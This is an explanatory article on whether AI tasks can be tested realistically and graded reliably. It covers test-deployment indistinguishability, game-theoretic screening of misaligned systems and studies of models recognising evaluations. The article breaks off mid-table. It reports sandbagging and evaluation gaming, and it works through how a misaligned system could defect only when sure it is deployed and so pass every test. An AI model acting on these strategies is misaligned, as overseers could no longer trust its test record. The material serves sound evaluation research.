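# Which AI tasks can be tested realistically and graded reliably, and what this costs in economic value

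## Test episodes, real use and the two conditions a task must meet

AI testing means running an AI system on chosen tasks and using what it does to predict how it will behave once people rely on it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) defines testing as any way of drawing conclusions about a system mainly from examples of inputs and outputs. This includes an exam for a chatbot or a staged day of office work, but not a mathematical proof that a program can never take a certain action, since the proof rests on the program's design. Developers use test results as feedback for training, as a filter for unsuitable systems, and as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

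All of this assumes that behaviour in tests carries over to real use. That assumption is much safer for some tasks than for others.

An episode is one run of an AI system on one task, from the instructions to the final result. In a test episode, an evaluator has staged or copied the task, and the result is not meant to affect the world. In real use (deployment), somebody acts on the result. The overseer is the person or organisation that decides, partly from tests, what people may use the system for. The grader is whatever is used to judge a result: a program, a human expert, another AI model or a later outcome.

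An accounting firm, the overseer in this example, might want an AI system to prepare its clients' tax returns. In a test episode, the system receives an invented client's papers (payslips, invoices, bank statements) and fills in the return. A grader marks the return, and nobody files it. In real use, the client signs the return and the tax authority acts on it.

### Ability and conduct

The firm wants to learn from its test returns whether the system can prepare a correct return and whether it will do so when the return counts.

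Tests are good at showing what a system can do. A string of correct returns on hard cases is hard to produce by accident, so the firm can conclude that the system is at least that capable. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, an essay that compares tests of AI with tests of people, gives the example of a translator's competency exam, which works because the translator has no reason to hide the skill.

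A low score is weaker evidence, because a system may perform below its ability. This is usually called sandbagging, and whether a system has a reason to do it depends on how the overseer uses the score. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model. The model was taking a biology exam, on its face an ability test, but had read in documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers to stay under the 50% threshold. It then decided that the situation was probably a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers.

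Conduct is harder to test than ability. Employers install cameras, separate duties, require a second signature and run audits rather than rely on a single test of an applicant's honesty. The essay calls testing ability "measurement" and testing conduct "oversight". It argues that measurement can often work, but that oversight fails against anyone with a reason to game it.

Testing an AI system differs from testing a person, and some of the differences favour the tester. Unlike an employer testing an accountant, an evaluator can run the same AI system on a task many times without it remembering the earlier runs, restrict what it knows about its situation, and to some extent inspect its internal workings. But an AI system may pick up cues that a person would miss, such as statistical patterns in the inputs or odd timings. The record of testing people therefore gives reason to doubt that tests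 of conduct work by default, but leaves open whether somebody could build one that does.

### The two conditions in a tax office

Suppose the firm thinks the system is equally likely to be sound or to understate income in one return out of 100. It runs 1,000 test returns and the grader finds no fault in any of them. An unsound system would pass them all with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the probability that the system is unsound falls from one half to about 1 in 23,000. Kovařík and colleagues present this calculation, for an AI coding assistant, as the naive form of a safety case. If the firm had skipped the tests and used an unsound system on 10,000 real returns, it could have expected about 100 of them to understate income.

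The calculation depends on two assumptions. It takes the rate of one in a hundred to be the same in tests as in real use, and it takes the grader to recognise an understated return on sight. Each corresponds to a condition that the task has to meet:

- Test episodes must be indistinguishable from real use, meaning that nothing the system observes lets it tell the one from the other better than chance.
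- The grader must be able to tell good results from bad.

A task is testable if the overseer has the resources to test it realistically and grade it reliably. Preparing a tax return for an employee with one payslip and no other income probably qualifies, because a convincing payslip takes minutes to make and the right answer can be worked out with arithmetic.

Now suppose the client is a bakery that the evaluator invented. The flour supplier on the invoices has no website, and the bank statement shows transfers on days when banks were closed. A system that can look such things up can tell that the bakery is not real. The grader is still reliable, but if the system behaves differently when it notices the bakery is fake, it may pass all 1,000 tests and then understate income in real use. A sound system and an unsound one would then produce the same clean record, so the odds would stay even,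 and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not change them.

The firm still has evidence of ability and a grader that works on real returns as well as invented ones. If one return in a hundred is bad and the firm checks every real return, it would on average find the first bad one at about the hundredth. Whether the firm can accept finding out this way depends on how much a bad return costs the client.

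A flawed simulation can produce misleading results even when the system isn't gaming the test. *The Argument*, a page that sets out the case for fundamental limits to AI evaluation, compares some test scenarios to a request for a realistic tax return for a company whose financial records contradict one another. There is no right way to fill in such a return, so what the system writes is poor evidence of both its ability and its conduct.

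The second condition can also fail by itself. Suppose the firm copies a past client's file so well that the system cannot tell it from a live case, and the return depends on whether certain costs qualify as research. The grader checks the sums and passes the return, although the claim has no basis. The system behaves in the tests as it will in real use, but about ten of the 1,000 test returns are bad and nobody at the firm knows it. This is worse than the bakery case because a pass no longer means that the return was correct, so the firm also loses its evidence of the system's ability. Checking real returns doesn't help if the same grader does it. The firm has to wait for a better grader, perhaps an audit by the tax authority some years later.

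Even if the grader catches one bad return in ten, the unsound system will pass the whole set of 1,000 more than a third of the time.

For a multinational group, both conditions may fail together. An invented group with dozens of subsidiaries is hard to make consistent, and specialists disagree about how much tax such a group owes. A system with a clean test record could then be sound, behave well only in tests, or behave badly everywhere in ways the grader misses. Spending money on only one condition helps less than it seems to. If the firm improves only the simulation, it can see how the system normally behaves but still can't grade that behavior reliably. Better graders would let it mark the test work accurately, but the system might still behave differently in real use. The firm could at least use those graders to check real returns afterwards.

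### The Volkswagen case

A system can behave differently under test without having intentions. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm health, at up to 40 times the legal standard. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

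Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists the inputs the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. These matched the conditions of the federal test, in which the car runs on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for vehicles. A car's computers have ordinary uses for most of these readings, so the regulators could hardly have withheld them.

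The instruments measured the exhaust accurately, but the test failed the first condition, and repeating it did not fix that. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that neither the programme under which manufacturers retest cars after production nor the EPA's own laboratory checks had indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered it when they fitted cars with sensors and drove them between Southern California and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the acceptable level and a Passat five to 20 times, though both had passed on the dynamometer. A BMW X5 averaged at or below the limit on the road, which makes it unlikely that the sensors were reading high. Yacobucci takes the BMW's result as a sign that Volkswagen could have met the standard with the technology of the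 time.

Measurements in real use revealed the software, and regulators could tolerate the wait for them because a single car does little harm. The first affected cars were from model year 2009, but the notice of violation didn't come until September 2015.

In the Volkswagen case, the intent to deceive came from people at the company. *The Argument* generalises this point: the strategy often comes from the company or training process that produced the tested object. But that process need not involve anyone who intends to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all episodes except those. Similarly, some weeds evolved to resemble crops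 because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different.

The grader can also be the weak point in such a process. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using human judgements of its attempts as the training signal. The hand learned movements that looked like grasping to the people judging them.

A strategic model is one that acts as if it took testing into account when choosing how to behave, whatever the cause. The cause may be a line of code, a selection effect in training, or the model's own reasoning about its situation. The definition leaves out motives because an overseer deciding about tax returns does not need to know whether the system has desires or understands anything.

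Not every model is strategic under this definition. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that tests give no information about how a system will behave in deployment when three conditions hold together: the system is strategic, it can distinguish testing from deployment, and only outcomes in deployment matter to it. If any of these conditions is missing, tests keep some of their value. For example, a system that recognises that the bakery is invented and prepares an honest return anyway will do the same in real use. An overseer cannot tell from the test record alone which kind of system produced it, but does not need to know if the system cannot distinguish the tests from deployment.

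### Where the question comes from

Economists have long studied how a principal, who wants a task done, should delegate it to an agent whose interests may differ. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) applies this approach to an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning that its objective conflicts with the principal's. The principal can neither pay nor punish the agent but can stage tests and hide from it whether a task is real. In the model, this both exposes misaligned agents and restrains those that go undetected. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegation.

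The 2024 model assumes that the principal always recognises whether the agent has done a test task well, an assumption Chen and colleagues call potentially critical. They consider it plausible for a proof of a mathematical conjecture but questionable for economically valuable work that involves longer-term planning and execution. They also question whether tests of such work can be made sufficiently indistinguishable from real use. They suggest, without offering evidence, that there may be a general trade-off between a task's economic value and how well people can simulate and grade it.

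They list three requirements: evaluators can simulate the task, they can grade it, and its result has consequences if and only if the system performs it in deployment. The definition of a test episode already covers the third, at least as far as the evaluator's intentions go. A tax return meets this requirement easily because nobody files the test copy, but the mathematical proof is harder because it is worth just as much if the system finds it during a test.

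The three economists then joined Kovařík and Conitzer in the 2025 position paper, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It argued more broadly that test designers should plan for strategic behaviour before it becomes common. In 2026 *Open Problems*, a list of research questions on the limits of AI evaluation, asked which tasks people can still evaluate effectively as AI systems become more capable. It offers some desirable properties as conjectures. The task should require little entanglement, which is the amount of information about its surroundings that a system receives while doing the task. The output should be verifiable, the task should break down into checkable steps, and the system should have no incentive to do it badly. According to *Open Problems*, even a rough division between tasks that people can delegate on the basis of tests and tasks that need additional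 safeguards would be useful.

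## What it means for a test episode to be indistinguishable from real use

Test episodes are indistinguishable from real use if every possible observation is equally probable in both. The system's observations include instructions, documents, dates, search results and replies to its questions. How often each one appears in tests depends on how the evaluator makes them. "Indistinguishable" compares the whole collection of test episodes with the whole collection of real ones, so it doesn't apply to a single episode or file.

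A guessing game measures how far tests fall short of being indistinguishable from real use. A fair coin toss selects a test file or a real one, and an observer who knows how both kinds usually look guesses which it is. The best possible guesser is right with probability 1/2 + D/2, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of test and real files. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) restates this standard result from cryptography. D is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between each observation's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

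Suppose 30% of the tax firm's invented files contain only round amounts, compared with 10% of its real files, and the files match in every other way. The shares of files with and without only round amounts each differ by 0.2, so D is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. The best strategy is to guess "test" when a file contains only round amounts and "real" otherwise, which is right 60% of the time.

The coin has to be fair. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 tests and prepares 10,000 real returns. If episodes were drawn at random from all 11,000, an observer who always guessed "real" would be right 91% of the time. With a fair coin, that strategy is right only half the time, so D measures only how well the observations distinguish tests from real returns.

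### What the observer sees, computes and remembers

A system that reads one document has less evidence about whether it is being tested than a system that works through a whole engagement. Suppose 1% of test documents carry a sign that real documents never carry. After one document, the best guesser is right 50.5% of the time. After 100 independent documents, it is right 82% of the time, because 100 test documents have a 63% chance of including at least one sign. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that if D is the distance between test and real data for one observation, the distance for n independent observations is at most 1 − (1 − D)^n. The distance often grows more slowly. If 51% of test documents and 50% of real documents have some feature, D is 0.01, as in the first example, but after 100 documents the best guesser is right only about 54%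 of the time.

The limit on growth assumes that the observations are independent, but a system that can search the web or question the client chooses each observation based on the last one. For example, it can discover that the bakery is invented by searching for its flour supplier. Cryptographers call such an observer adaptive, and *Towards the Impossibility of Non-Signalling Privacy Amplification from Time-Like Ordering Constraints* (2012) allows for adaptive observers in its measure of how well an observer can tell two systems apart.

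The best possible guesser also has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Suppose an evaluator produces the reference numbers on a bank statement with a cryptographic generator, starting from a short secret key. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key and find the one that fits. A real system could not, so the numbers would look random to it. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) distinguishes statistical indistinguishability, which holds against any observer, from computational indistinguishability, which holds only against efficient ones. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* defines an observer's advantage as how much more often it answers "test" for one distribution than for the other, and the advantage of any class of observers as that of its best member.

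An overseer needs only the weaker, computational standard, but has to know which observers to include. *Open Problems* lists this requirement as an obstacle to proving anything about the cost of realistic tests. It also sketches an experiment with observers of increasing strength: a system busy with an unrelated task that may notice something odd, a system asked afterwards whether the setting was real, a system looking for inconsistencies, and checks that people write by hand. A test environment that fools a busy system can still fail against one that is looking for inconsistencies, and it can stop working when the firm replaces its system with a more capable one.

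Memory counts as something the system observes. If the firm plans exactly 1,000 tests and the system knows this and can count, it will know after the last test that the next return is real, even if the file perfectly matches the test files. The remedy is what game theorists call imperfect recall, in which the player forgets information it once had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a special form, absentmindedness, in which the player cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. Chen and colleagues suggest putting an AI system in this position by running many copies of it side by side or by resetting it to the same starting state before each episode.

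### Why a realistic test may still be distinguishable

When people judge a test realistic, they report that they themselves cannot tell it from real use. Another kind of observer may still find differences in the spacing of timestamps or the frequency of certain words.

A reviewer may also wrongly reject a test file as too absurd to be real. Real clients often send unreadable scans, contradictory figures and receipts for the wrong year, so tidying a test file may make it easier to recognise as a test.

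Since the definition compares two distributions, the overseer can also change the one from real use. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting deployment inputs to match those in testing. The tax firm could put every case, invented or real, on the same form, with numbers in place of names, and give its system no access to the web. The form would look artificial, but equally so in testing and in real use.

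Evaluation awareness and deployment awareness differ in a similar way. Suppose nine in ten invented files contain an obvious mistake that never occurs in real ones. The system can then recognise most tests, but it can never be certain that a case is real. Suppose instead that the invented files are flawless, but one real case in a hundred involves a live exchange with the tax authority that no evaluator can imitate. The system can then be certain that those cases are real, but it can never be certain that it is in a test.

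The two abilities are connected, because the absence of a sign is also evidence. If nine in ten tests contain a mistake, a file without one is ten times as probable in real use as in a test. But calculating what a misaligned system would do shows that the two abilities have very different consequences for the overseer.

### What a misaligned system does when it cannot tell

Kovařík and colleagues consider an overseer who runs N tests and deploys the system only if none of them reveals a defection, meaning a deliberately bad result. Because the system cannot tell tests from real use and remembers nothing between episodes, it can choose only the probability p of defecting in any given episode.

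A misaligned system in this model gets 1 for each defection in real use and u for each time it complies, where u is less than 1. It gets 0 if the overseer does not deploy it, and nothing that happens in a test has any value to it in itself. It passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, after which each real use is worth p + (1 − p)u on average. It therefore maximises

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u].

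The number of real uses multiplies the whole expression and does not affect the best p. To find that p, write q for 1 − p, the probability of complying. The expression becomes q^N − (1 − u)q^(N+1). Its slope is Nq^(N−1) − (N + 1)(1 − u)q^N, which is zero when q = N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)]. So

p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)],

or p = 0 if this formula gives a negative number.

If u = 0, the system is indifferent between complying in real use and not being in use at all, and p is 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, p is 1/1,001, and the chance of passing them all is (1,000/1,001)^1,000, or about 37%. If the system passes, 10,000 real uses will contain about 10 defections.

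The formula reaches zero when N/(N + 1) is at least 1 − u, or equivalently when u is at least 1/(N + 1). A system that gains at least this much from complying never defects, because it would lose more from the small risk of failing a test than it would gain from defecting. With 1,000 tests, the results depend on u as follows.

| Value of complying, u | Defection rate, p | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 real uses, if it passes |
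|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | practically zero | about 5,000 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | about 1 in 57,000 | about 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | about 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The table shows that much depends on u, which an overseer cannot observe. But the overseer can bound the expected number of defections without knowing u. Before the tests begin, the expected number in 10,000 real uses is 10,000 × p(1 − p)^1,000, which is at most about 3.7 for any value of p. The number stays small because a system that defects often will almost certainly fail the tests, and one that defects rarely does little damage. This holds whether the system is strategic or simply makes mistakes at a fixed rate, as long as the rate is the same in tests as in real use.

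Adding tests does not always make detection more likely. When u is 0, the chance of passing stays close to 37% whether the overseer runs 100 tests or 10,000, because the system defects less often as the number of tests rises. The extra tests still reduce the number of defections in real use, from about 99 to about 1.

Kovařík and colleagues warn that adding more tests cannot make the harm from a misaligned system as small as one likes if the grader misses some kinds of harm, or if the system can sometimes be sure that it is in real use.

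### Screening and disciplining

The calculation shows both effects that Chen and colleagues describe. Screening exposes misaligned systems before deployment, and disciplining restrains those that pass.

In their model, the overseer gains G from a good result in real use and loses 1 from a bad one. An aligned system shares the overseer's preferences. A misaligned system gains R from a bad result and loses 1 from a good one. Both the overseer and the system get 0 if the system is not deployed. Dividing the misaligned system's payoffs by R gives those of Kovařík and colleagues with u = −1/R. Because u is negative, this is the harsher case, in which the system gets a higher payoff from staying out of use than from complying.

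Such a system will behave well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, because deployment would be a loss to it if it behaved well more often. The overseer gains from deploying a system known to be misaligned only if it behaves well more than 1/(G + 1) of the time. If R is greater than 1/G, some rates of good behaviour benefit both sides, so a bargain is possible. Otherwise, the overseer can do no better than screen out misaligned systems.

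When G = 1 and R = 1/2, the misaligned system will behave well at most a third of the time, but the overseer needs it to behave well at least half the time. The overseer should deploy the system only if it behaves well in every test. With five tests, the misaligned system's best choice is to behave well about 28% of the time, and it passes all five about once in 600 attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing falls with every additional test and approaches zero.

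If R = 3, the misaligned system will behave well up to three quarters of the time. The overseer can announce that it will run many tests and deploy any system that does well in slightly less than 75% of them. A misaligned system then does just enough to qualify, and because it cannot tell tests from real use, it behaves equally well in both. If half of all systems are misaligned, the overseer gains close to 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 if it identified and rejected every misaligned system.

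The overseer can get misaligned systems to behave well with probability 0.75 only if it fixes the number of tests and the deployment rule in advance and keeps to them. Without that commitment, an overseer who knows that even misaligned systems behave well this often would rather deploy a system that has failed than reject it. A system that expects this has no reason to behave well.

Screening can still work when the overseer can't commit in advance to a rule for rejecting systems. With G = 1 and R = 3, it is enough to run two tests and reject any system that fails either one. The misaligned system then behaves well exactly half the time, so deploying it is worth nothing to the overseer. The overseer therefore loses nothing by rejecting it after a failure and has no reason to change the rule. The overseer's average gain is 0.5, which Chen and colleagues prove is the most it can get in any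 equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its plan.

They also consider a system that remembers its earlier episodes. The overseer can still keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99 with equal probability, and deploying after that many good results. When R is small, a misaligned system's best choice is to defect at once, and it escapes only if the overseer drew zero. But this scheme requires the overseer to deploy an untested system after drawing zero, which an overseer who is free to reconsider would refuse to do.

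This problem is general. Wherever the series of tests might end, a system with a memory knows when it has reached the last possible episode, and it defects there. The overseer foresees this and declines to deploy at that point, which makes the episode before it the last one, and so on back to the start. For G = 1, R = 3 and equal odds of alignment, the overseer's best average gains with many tests are:

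| | Overseer keeps to a fixed plan | Overseer can change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| System without memory of earlier tests | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| System with memory, random number of tests | 0.75 | 0 |

The overseer would get the same zero by deciding without any tests. Imperfect recall therefore helps most when the overseer cannot make a binding promise.

These theorems describe a simple world in which each system makes one choice between good and bad, and knows or can infer how many tests there are and what the overseer will do with the results. Tewolde and colleagues extend the setting to several scenarios and several rounds of real use, such as a vehicle that drives in cities, on highways and off-road. A misaligned agent may then behave perfectly in one scenario to keep the chance to defect in another, so a clean record in city driving does not establish that the agent is harmless on the highway.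 The agent's best plan is also harder to calculate. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known for solving every case, and a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer did not finish on the larger simulated tests. An overseer may therefore have to approximate what a strategic system would do in a realistic set of tests.

### When real use reveals itself

Chen and colleagues then allow the system to receive clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Screening still works in the limit of many tests if every possible clue has at least some minimum probability of occurring in a test. It also requires that the overseer commit to deploying the system only after a perfect record, and that the misaligned system prefer staying out of use to complying.

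The proof is short. A misaligned system that behaved well after every clue would lose by being deployed, so it must sometimes defect after at least one clue. That clue keeps appearing in tests, so the system eventually defects in one of them. This holds even if the clues are accurate and linked from one test to the next. But the theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and for one kind of noisy clue, the number of tests needed before the paper's formulas apply grows without limit as the system gets better at recognising tests.

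Test episodes are distinguishable from real use if something can occur only in real use. Kovařík and colleagues, drawing on the earlier paper, describe a system that in each episode either learns nothing about which setting it is in or finds a "smoking gun" that proves it. A misaligned system complies when it is sure it is in a test and defects when it is sure it is in real use. When it finds no proof, its behaviour depends on how often each kind of proof appears.

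If a system can often recognize real use with certainty, it can comply whenever it is unsure and defect only when it knows it isn't being tested. It will then pass every test, however many are added. If it can often recognize tests but can never be certain that it is in real use, waiting for certainty is pointless. To defect at all, it has to do so in doubtful cases, some of which are tests.

The formula that Chen and colleagues derive for this situation shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose again that u = 0.

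| What the system recognises | Number of tests | Chance of passing | Defections in 10,000 real uses, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 37% | about 10 |
| 90% of tests | 1,000 | 37% | about 100 |
| 90% of tests | 10,000 | 37% | about 10 |
| 1% of real uses | 1,000 | 100% | about 100 |
| 1% of real uses | 10,000 | 100% | about 100 |

A system that recognises 90% of tests behaves as if the overseer had run only the other 10%. The overseer can make up for this by running ten times as many tests, though that is expensive. But if a system recognises 1% of real uses and misbehaves only in those, it never fails a test, however many the overseer runs. With 1,000 tests, real use needs to be recognisable in only about one in 1,001 episodes for this to happen.

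Ranking these cases by the best guesser's advantage would reverse their order. Given a single episode, the guesser is right 95% of the time when nine in ten tests are recognizable, and 50.5% of the time when one in a hundred real uses is. Zero advantage guarantees that the system cannot behave differently in tests, but a small advantage guarantees much less, because what matters is whether the clues appear in tests or in real use.

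The threshold depends on what the system gains by complying. If u is −1, so that the system loses as much by complying as it gains by defecting, screening breaks down only when real use is recognizable at least half the time, because the system loses too much by complying to wait for rare chances to defect. An overseer who doesn't know u cannot rely on this.

Srivastava reaches a related limit without assuming that the system is strategic. He considers a safe and an unsafe system that respond identically to all inputs except a set he calls triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. For example, snow could be a trigger for a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but is used where it snows all winter. The evaluator has black-box access, seeing only inputs and outputs, and cannot see the inputs of real use.

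After m independent tests, any estimate of the harm in real use will then be off by an average of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for one of the two systems, where L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others. Suppose returns with foreign income make up one in 10,000 test files but a fifth of real ones, and the unsafe system gets all of them wrong while the safe one gets them all right. After 1,000 tests, the firm's estimate of the share of incorrect returns will be off by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points for one of the systems.

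This bound describes the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained systems behave this way. It also assumes that the evaluator draws test inputs at random from a fixed source. For an evaluator who chooses each input after seeing the earlier responses, he proves a much weaker bound. His construction for that case scatters the triggers at random, which makes them on average as rare in real use as in tests. He needs a secret key to make triggers practically absent from tests but present in every real use. Someone on the deployment side uses the key to mark each input, and no evaluator can produce the mark in a reasonable time. This theorem relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

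The bound for random tests follows from familiar steps that a reader can check. The preprint as a whole needs more careful reading, because in a later proof about inspecting a system's internal workings, Srivastava finds partway through that the stated result does not follow and replaces it.

### Three cases that test the definition

Srivastava's evaluator cannot use real inputs, but a tax firm can keep its clients' files and give them to the system again. Using only genuine documents does not make these replayed requests indistinguishable from real use. If the firm replays only the cases that later caused trouble, and these make up 1% of real files, a system that can spot such cases will recognise nearly every test. The firm can avoid this problem by choosing the files at random.

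The date is harder to fake, because a system with web access may discover that the client has since published its accounts for the year. The record also doesn't answer every question the system might ask. If it asks the client about a missing receipt and nobody asked at the time, the evaluator has to invent a reply. A replayed request may therefore be indistinguishable from real use when the system first reads it, but distinguishable once the system starts searching the web or asking questions.

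The firm can avoid all of this by choosing which episodes count as tests after the work is done. The system prepares 100 real returns, and the firm then picks ten at random, holds them back for a thorough check and files the rest. Nothing distinguishes the test returns from the others while the system is working, so even the best guesser has exactly zero advantage, however long the interaction.

But the firm has to rely on the system for 90 returns before it finishes checking the other ten. The method also works only if the firm can hold back everything the system does. If the system emails the client or moves money while working on a return, the episode has already affected the world, so it isn't a test.

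Finally, even a task that evaluators and users submit in the same words can reveal a test if it is much more common in tests than in real use. Suppose both ask whether a freelance designer can deduct the cost of a home office. If this question makes up one in 100 test requests but one in a million real ones, seeing it multiplies the odds of a test by 10,000, so the system should conclude that it is probably being tested. The same is true of public benchmark questions that users occasionally try out.

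Tests would be indistinguishable from real use only if evaluators asked each question as rarely as users do. The screening theorem of Chen and colleagues requires only that whatever occurs in real use also occurs in tests with some minimum frequency, which can differ from its frequency in real use. Evaluators can work towards this by collecting the requests that users send, including the rare ones. Testing requests that users never send is wasteful, but a misaligned system can safely defect on requests that appear only in real use.

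## How often current models can tell tests from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues set the early baseline in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models to tell which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists the best scores from that study as 0.83 on the whole collection and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a system acts through tools such as a code editor.

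The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the previous section's guessing game, the observer sees one file at a time instead of comparing two. With a well-chosen cut-off, a model that scores 0.83 would win that game at least 70% of the time, and one that scores 0.95 at least 84%.

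### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues showed each model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They picked five wordings of the question that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and used the same five for all the others. Li and colleagues, at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, instead assembled 20 questions and searched for the best combination of up to five for each model. They found that using the same five for every model can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

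Their own collection has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The rise within families is better evidence of a trend than the rise in the top score since 2025, which comes from comparing two studies that used different transcripts.

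Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026) writes in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These scores depend on which model produced the transcripts. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic. Which model was in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none. A study that draws its real transcripts mostly from one developer's models can therefore rank the judges wrongly. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect, but their real transcripts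 come from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Li and colleagues ask models directly whether they are being tested. They treat the score as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hid what it had recognised would get a low score. The method also cannot show whether a model would have considered the question during the task without being asked.

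### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an evaluator can count how often they mention that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated jobs at an AI company, where the model had chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first and in 26.5% when it did not. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding rates were 17.1% and 12.7%. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the job as real.

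Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use when Souly and colleagues asked both models directly. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its full reasoning.

More recent models often mention tests in their reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

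Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5's stated awareness of being tested is "significantly higher than in prior models". It adds that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do not always state their awareness. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a reasoning step mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, although their behavior did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

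A falling rate may therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it writes less about them. The second possibility matters more for Astra than for its predecessors, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Two counts of the same model's remarks can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found the model remarked on being tested more often than recent models did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic considered the Petri result wrong.

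### Probing internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even if its output doesn't mention this. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while processing text. The probes distinguished test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

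Internal evidence suggested that in about 29% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, a newer commercial model, privately considered whether it was being tested. This figure comes from *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card from Anthropic, the model's developer.

Probing does not require asking the model a leading question or relying on its written reasoning. But outsiders usually cannot probe commercial models, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its behavior changes.

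### Tests built from real conversations

Because models easily recognise staged tests, OpenAI has tried reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data. They remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model awaiting release writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

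Researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. One measure was "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
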